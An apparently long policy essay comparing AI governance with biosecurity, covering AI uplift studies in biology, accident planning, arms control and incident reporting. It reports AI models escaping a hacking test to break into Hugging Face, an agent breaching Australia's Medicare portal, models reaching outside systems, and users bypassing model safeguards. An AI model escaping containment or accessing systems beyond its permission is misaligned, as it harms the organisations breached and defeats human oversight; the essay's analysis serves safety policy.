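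A model's test score doesn't show what a person can do with its help. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 people with little or no biology experience difficult problems to solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several AI models, and the rest could use only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the tests had scores for experts working without AI, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. The models often did better still on their own, so the novices were not making full use of them. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

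That study involved no laboratory work, but Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a laboratory version in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the best AI models of the day, with the models' safety filters off. Each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and participants received no instructions or equipment training. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

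| Outcome | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only nine people finished the core sequence, four with AI and five without. The difference in growing cells fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. But the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI lowers the chance, to 2.62. People with AI did get further, with more of them reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

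These findings could mean that AI is removing the knowledge barrier. People with no background can now answer questions that used to require a specialist, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites work in which current models accurately guided a user through recovering a live virus from purchased DNA. The findings could also mean that a lack of hands-on skill still holds novices back. Both studies used models from about mid-2025, including some of the same ones, so better AI probably doesn't explain why the effect was large for computer tasks and small for lab work. The review also suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

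The second reading fits the headline result of the laboratory trial, but the details fit it less well. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, the sort of task that people supposedly learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet-only group also managed it, far more than the researchers expected. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source, so video may already convey some of what Endo could not get from a book. AI users had more trouble with a task that required analysing DNA sequences, where the models often gave wrong answers. That was a failure of the models' knowledge, which newer models may well have fixed.

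The trial also turned out to be too small. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people finished, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues say that their results should not serve as a worst-case estimate, and the models they tested are now well over a year old. The trial is good evidence that AI in 2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it is much weaker evidence about AI in 2027.

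These beginners were also not much like Aum's Endo, who had years of scientific training in a neighbouring field. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that people with such training may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A virologist who knows how to keep a laboratory clean, and who can tell when an answer makes no sense, might gain far more from an AI tutor than an undergraduate does. Neither trial tested such people, and for Danzig's question that is the most important experiment they left undone.

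AI would have done less for Aum's other problems. The cult ignored animal tests showing that its toxin did not work, so it might have ignored a chatbot too. AI's effect on secrecy depends on where the model runs. Aum feared leaving a trail, and a group that asks a company's AI model for help leaves one on the company's servers. If the group downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, no company sees the questions. A downloaded model may also be less likely to refuse. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was only a few months behind the leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks set by the safety organisation SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

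## What follows for governing AI, and do the biological lessons transfer?

Nobody can take back a model like GLM-5.2 once people have downloaded it. In *Technology Roulette*, Danzig bases his recommendations on the assumption that much of the danger will be similarly irreversible. In the CNAS summary, he sees "no apparent paths" for eliminating the risk of losing control or even keeping it from growing. He therefore concentrates on making accidents rarer and limiting the damage when they happen. He was writing for American military and intelligence agencies in 2018, so applying his advice to today's AI companies requires some inference.

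### Planning for accidents

Danzig wants the Pentagon to shift some of the immense energy it puts into preparing for enemies to preparing for accidents. "Error is as important as malevolence," he said in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018). The article describes a case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which a Patriot missile battery's computer misidentified a British jet as hostile, the operator did not override it in time, and the missile killed both crew. The US Army then ordered its batteries off automatic mode. One unit misunderstood an order and switched the mode back on by accident, and a US Navy pilot died.

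Governments tend to put off this kind of preparation. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes a long-standing reluctance to spend money on protection against threats that may never appear.

A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, illustrates the kind of problem a rehearsal could uncover. According to the defence publication War on the Rocks, the company's security team tried to investigate with American commercial AI services, but the services' safety controls blocked the work, so the team used a Chinese model instead. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities, which OpenAI was running with loosened safety limits. AI companies could have arranged access for trusted investigators in advance.

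At the level of national government, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, in *Infinite Potential*, report on exercises that RAND built around a "robot insurgency".

Biodefence is a good model for this kind of planning because much of the response is the same whatever the cause. A person with anthrax needs antibiotics whether the spores leaked or someone mailed them. If an AI agent scrambles a hospital's records, the hospital needs its backups whether the damage was accidental or deliberate.

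### Designing for failure

Danzig also wants agencies to judge a new system by how well it works, how it fails, and how easily people can recover. He wants them to do this before they depend on the system, because he thinks regaining control afterwards is "exceedingly costly, perhaps impossible". His evidence is the insecurity of computer networks, the subject of his 2014 report *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Report Warns of Inherent Risks in Cyber Technology* quotes its central point, that these systems "grant unprecedented powers" but "also make users less secure". Danzig advised the owners of critical systems to give up some features and keep people and non-digital equipment as a backup outside the network.

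This seems to conflict with his later view that humans in the loop bring little benefit. But a person outside the network can check the computer against her own information, which an operator who sees only what the computer shows her can't do. A power company that lets AI balance its grid could act on both views by keeping some gauges whose readings don't pass through the AI and having staff practise running the grid from them.

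Danzig suggested built-in off switches for technologies that might spread out of control. The Stuxnet worm had a date after which it shut down, and a DARPA programme called Safe Genes has tried to design similar switches for altered DNA. Biologists have worked on the problem since the 1970s, when Roy Curtiss engineered a strain of *E. coli* that needed nutrients rarely found outside a laboratory, for use in gene-splicing experiments.

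These safeguards have limits in both fields. Evolution can disable an organism's kill switch, because a mutation that breaks it can help the organism outbreed its relatives. A person who downloads an AI model can often train its restrictions away. The Stuxnet computer worm had already spread long before its shut-off date.

Danzig's report also reprints a checklist that Jason Matheny used for new programmes when he ran IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. It includes these questions:

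- How long would a major rival, or a terrorist group with al-Qaeda's resources, need to weaponise the technology after learning of it?
- Would the United States regret having developed it if someone leaked, stole or copied it?
- How might foreign intelligence services misread the programme?
- Can defences come before the offensive capability, or alongside it?

Rivals would probably need only months to catch up with an AI system that finds software flaws, so the decision depends heavily on whether defenders can use the system first. The checklist suits an agency that can cancel a programme, but it is less useful to a company with competitors, because the company can expect them to go ahead anyway.

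### Working with opponents

Danzig calls working with opponents the most demanding part of his advice. He wants agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties. His model is nuclear arms control, which he thinks made the world safer despite laborious negotiations and imperfect results. But he also told Breaking Defense that nuclear weapons were easier to control than AI or gene editing, partly because they cannot copy themselves. Biology is therefore a closer precedent for cooperation on AI, and the main treaty on biological weapons has a poor record.

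The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons. The same bacteria can be used to make a vaccine or a weapon, so the drafters banned purposes instead of listing organisms. Harris explains in *Dual-Use Threats* that members may not make or keep biological agents in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This wording also covers organisms that nobody could have made in 1972.

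But a purpose is hard to see from outside, and the convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its weapons programme into the largest in the world. Harris estimates that at its peak the programme had some 65,000 people in dozens of facilities. Its civilian side, Biopreparat, hid among pharmaceutical and industrial research and worked on germs that resist antibiotics and vaccines. The Sverdlovsk leak had aroused suspicion in 1979, but outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after scientists began to defect in the late 1980s. By then US officials were claiming that the number of countries with such programmes had risen from four to ten since the convention.

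Members spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and inspections. China and several non-aligned countries wanted technical assistance and an end to export controls, while Russia tried to narrow the ban. In Washington, the White House favoured making cheating riskier and more expensive, but government departments wanted to shield biodefence work and American drug companies. The George W. Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001. Members have met regularly since then, but Harris thinks the meetings have achieved little.

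An AI treaty with inspections would probably meet the same objections. Inspectors checking a ban on AI cyberweapons would want to see classified code and companies' most valuable models. They could count chips and measure electricity use, whereas similar measurements of bacterial stocks are of little use. But a data centre training a model to attack software can look much like one training a model to repair it, just as a Biopreparat laboratory looked like a drug company.

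The Soviet case is a strong argument against relying on an unverified ban, but a weaker one against Danzig's more modest proposals. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union also signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for warships and aircraft near each other and required the two navies to meet regularly. The agreement survived the Cold War. Each navy could see whether the other was following the rules, and neither wanted a collision. A hotline for runaway cyber agents would have some of the same advantages, because both sides would lose from a mistaken retaliation. A promise not to build such agents would have the same weakness as the biological convention, because neither side could verify that the other was keeping it.

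### Reporting AI accidents

AI companies have begun to report some of their accidents. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in to its systems on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible. On 30 July, according to War on the Rocks, Anthropic said that a review of its own tests had found three more cases of models reaching outside systems. In two of them, the affected organisations had not noticed.

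A case in Australia took much longer to come out. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

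News of an accident can take three months to reach the government of Australia, a close American ally, so we can't assume it would reach a rival government in the hours before the rival decides whether to retaliate.

Such delays can come from slow detection or slow disclosure, which need different remedies. A legal deadline that runs from the day of discovery speeds up disclosure but doesn't help find accidents that no one has noticed. Anthropic's review was valuable because the company looked for such accidents. Klotz could count laboratory incidents only because US laboratories have to report them. A similar duty for AI developers would also have to cover victims abroad, since an agent can cause harm in another country without anyone there handling it.

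### The case for speed

By 2025 Danzig was more worried about delay. He told ChinaTalk that the Defense Department did not need a wake-up call about AI but needed "to get out of bed." The first mover's temporary advantage is central to *The Fierce Urgency of Now*, his paper on AI and cybersecurity, which RAND published in July 2025.

Later evidence supports Danzig on the value of going first. In 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected firms early access to a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that, relative to Chinese firms, which had no access, these firms more than doubled their disclosures of flaws within six months. The increase was largest for the most serious flaws. The comparison would mislead if something else changed how either group disclosed flaws in those months. It also does not show how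 long the advantage lasts once similar models spread.

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) judges that advances in AI will probably favour attackers in the near term, which makes a head start more valuable to defenders, but only if they use it. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare giving defenders early access with imposing a quarantine, which gives doctors time to make and distribute vaccines but doesn't cure anyone. In software, someone still has to decide which flaws matter most and get the repairs to the organisations that need them.

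Danzig's practical proposals begin with expertise inside government, which he finds badly lacking at senior levels. US Cyber Command borrows many of its civilian staff from the National Security Agency for two or three years, and its military staff rotate in the same way, so few people make a career of cyber operations. He contrasts this with Special Operations Command, which worked because the armed services had already trained and promoted specialists. He wants civilian leaders to promote officers who understand AI to the highest ranks, so that ambitious junior officers will study it too.

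Danzig also wants the government to invest in AI companies, exchange staff with them and have a say in what they release and how they build safeguards. When ChinaTalk asked for precedents, he pointed to the pharmaceutical industry, which sells mainly to private customers but responded to government incentives to develop COVID-19 vaccines. He thinks close collaboration would help companies too, because they could demand assurances about how the military uses their models.

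If collaboration fails, Danzig expects the government to get its way through regulation, which he dislikes. He compares superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to a private army so large that the government cannot control it. His historical example is the British East India Company, whose army grew to twice the size of the British government's. He admits he has no satisfying answer to who would then restrain the government.

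The US government has since adopted a limited version of early access. A 2026 executive order assigns a small group of national security officials to set a classified threshold for AI models' hacking abilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organisation. Participating developers let the government examine a model above that threshold for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The British think tank RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the arrangement as voluntary, and R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* reports that the period came down from 90 days.

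Thirty days may be enough to discover what a model can do, but probably not to repair much. The gains from Project Glasswing built up over six months. According to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, the government shares the details of its review process only with the participating companies. Some secrecy makes sense, since published tests could help attackers. But it also stops outsiders from checking whether officials use the thirty days to fix software flaws or to collect them for their own attacks.

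### Does the call for speed contradict the earlier warning?

In 2018 Danzig warned that pursuing superiority would probably make accidents more likely, and in 2025 he told the Pentagon to hurry. Critics could fairly say that hurrying creates the conditions he warned about. A temporary lead has to be renewed with every new model, so an organisation that relies on it may never find time to stop and redesign. The organisation will depend on systems before anyone has learned how they fail. Rivals will notice the rush and speed up too.

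Haste can do damage even when its purpose is purely defensive. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

In Danzig's defence, he never asked the United States to give up its lead. Much of what he wants to speed up is learning and repair. Officials who understand AI are more likely to notice when it is going wrong. Neither an escaped AI agent nor a foreign spy can exploit a repaired flaw, so patching reduces the risk from both accidents and attacks. Danzig kept warning about accidents in 2025, and he told ChinaTalk that competition "may cause all kinds of bad acts". His advice is also consistent with *Driving in the Dark*, where he wanted faster decisions because he distrusted forecasts.

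This defence works for expertise and for patching, provided that companies test their repairs and release them to a few customers first. It doesn't work for Danzig's suggestion of hiding code in rivals' software, which could misfire. Whether it works for quick adoption of AI in weapons depends on whether commanders can withdraw a system that goes wrong. He doesn't offer a rule for deciding when haste is safe. A sensible one would be to move quickly only when people can reverse a mistake.

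### Where AI and biology differ

*AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) draws on five workshops with experts in AI safety and in deterring such weapons. It concludes that AI complicates traditional thinking about arms races and the balance between attack and defence. The paper is a research agenda, so it gives reasons to be careful about borrowing rules but doesn't settle which ones to borrow.

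Controlling a pathogen by counting stocks achieves little, Harris explains, because someone can grow a large amount from a tiny sample. AI models are even easier to copy, and a thief needs no laboratory to maintain them. But building a leading model from scratch takes huge numbers of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, which governments can track. For the purpose of material controls, AI is therefore more like a nuclear weapon while a company is training it and more like a pathogen once the weights have been stolen or released.

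AI is harder to ban than biological weapons because it has more legitimate uses. Few people have a peaceful reason to keep large quantities of weaponised anthrax, so the Biological Weapons Convention could outlaw it without disrupting much legitimate work. A ban on AI that finds software flaws would also take it away from the people who repair them.

The same fact makes early access more valuable in cybersecurity than in biology. A model that finds a software flaw can often help fix it immediately. A new vaccine takes about a decade by Danzig's estimate, so giving biologists early access to a powerful model would not immunise anyone before its public release. Danzig's argument for speed therefore doesn't apply to biological attacks planned with AI's help, where older biodefence measures such as stockpiles and early detection still matter more.

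Private ownership of AI changes who can enforce the rules. Governments ran the Soviet and American weapons programmes, and they can withdraw funding from risky research on pathogens. AI companies have other sources of funds. As *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* points out, a private firm excluded Chinese and Russian companies from Project Glasswing, with much the same effect as an export control. A treaty on AI would do little unless each government also passed laws binding its own companies.

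The biggest weakness in the comparison with laboratory safety is that AI can act on its own. The models that reached Hugging Face got out of their test, and later models may be better at escaping, so engineers will need to retest the barriers with every new model.
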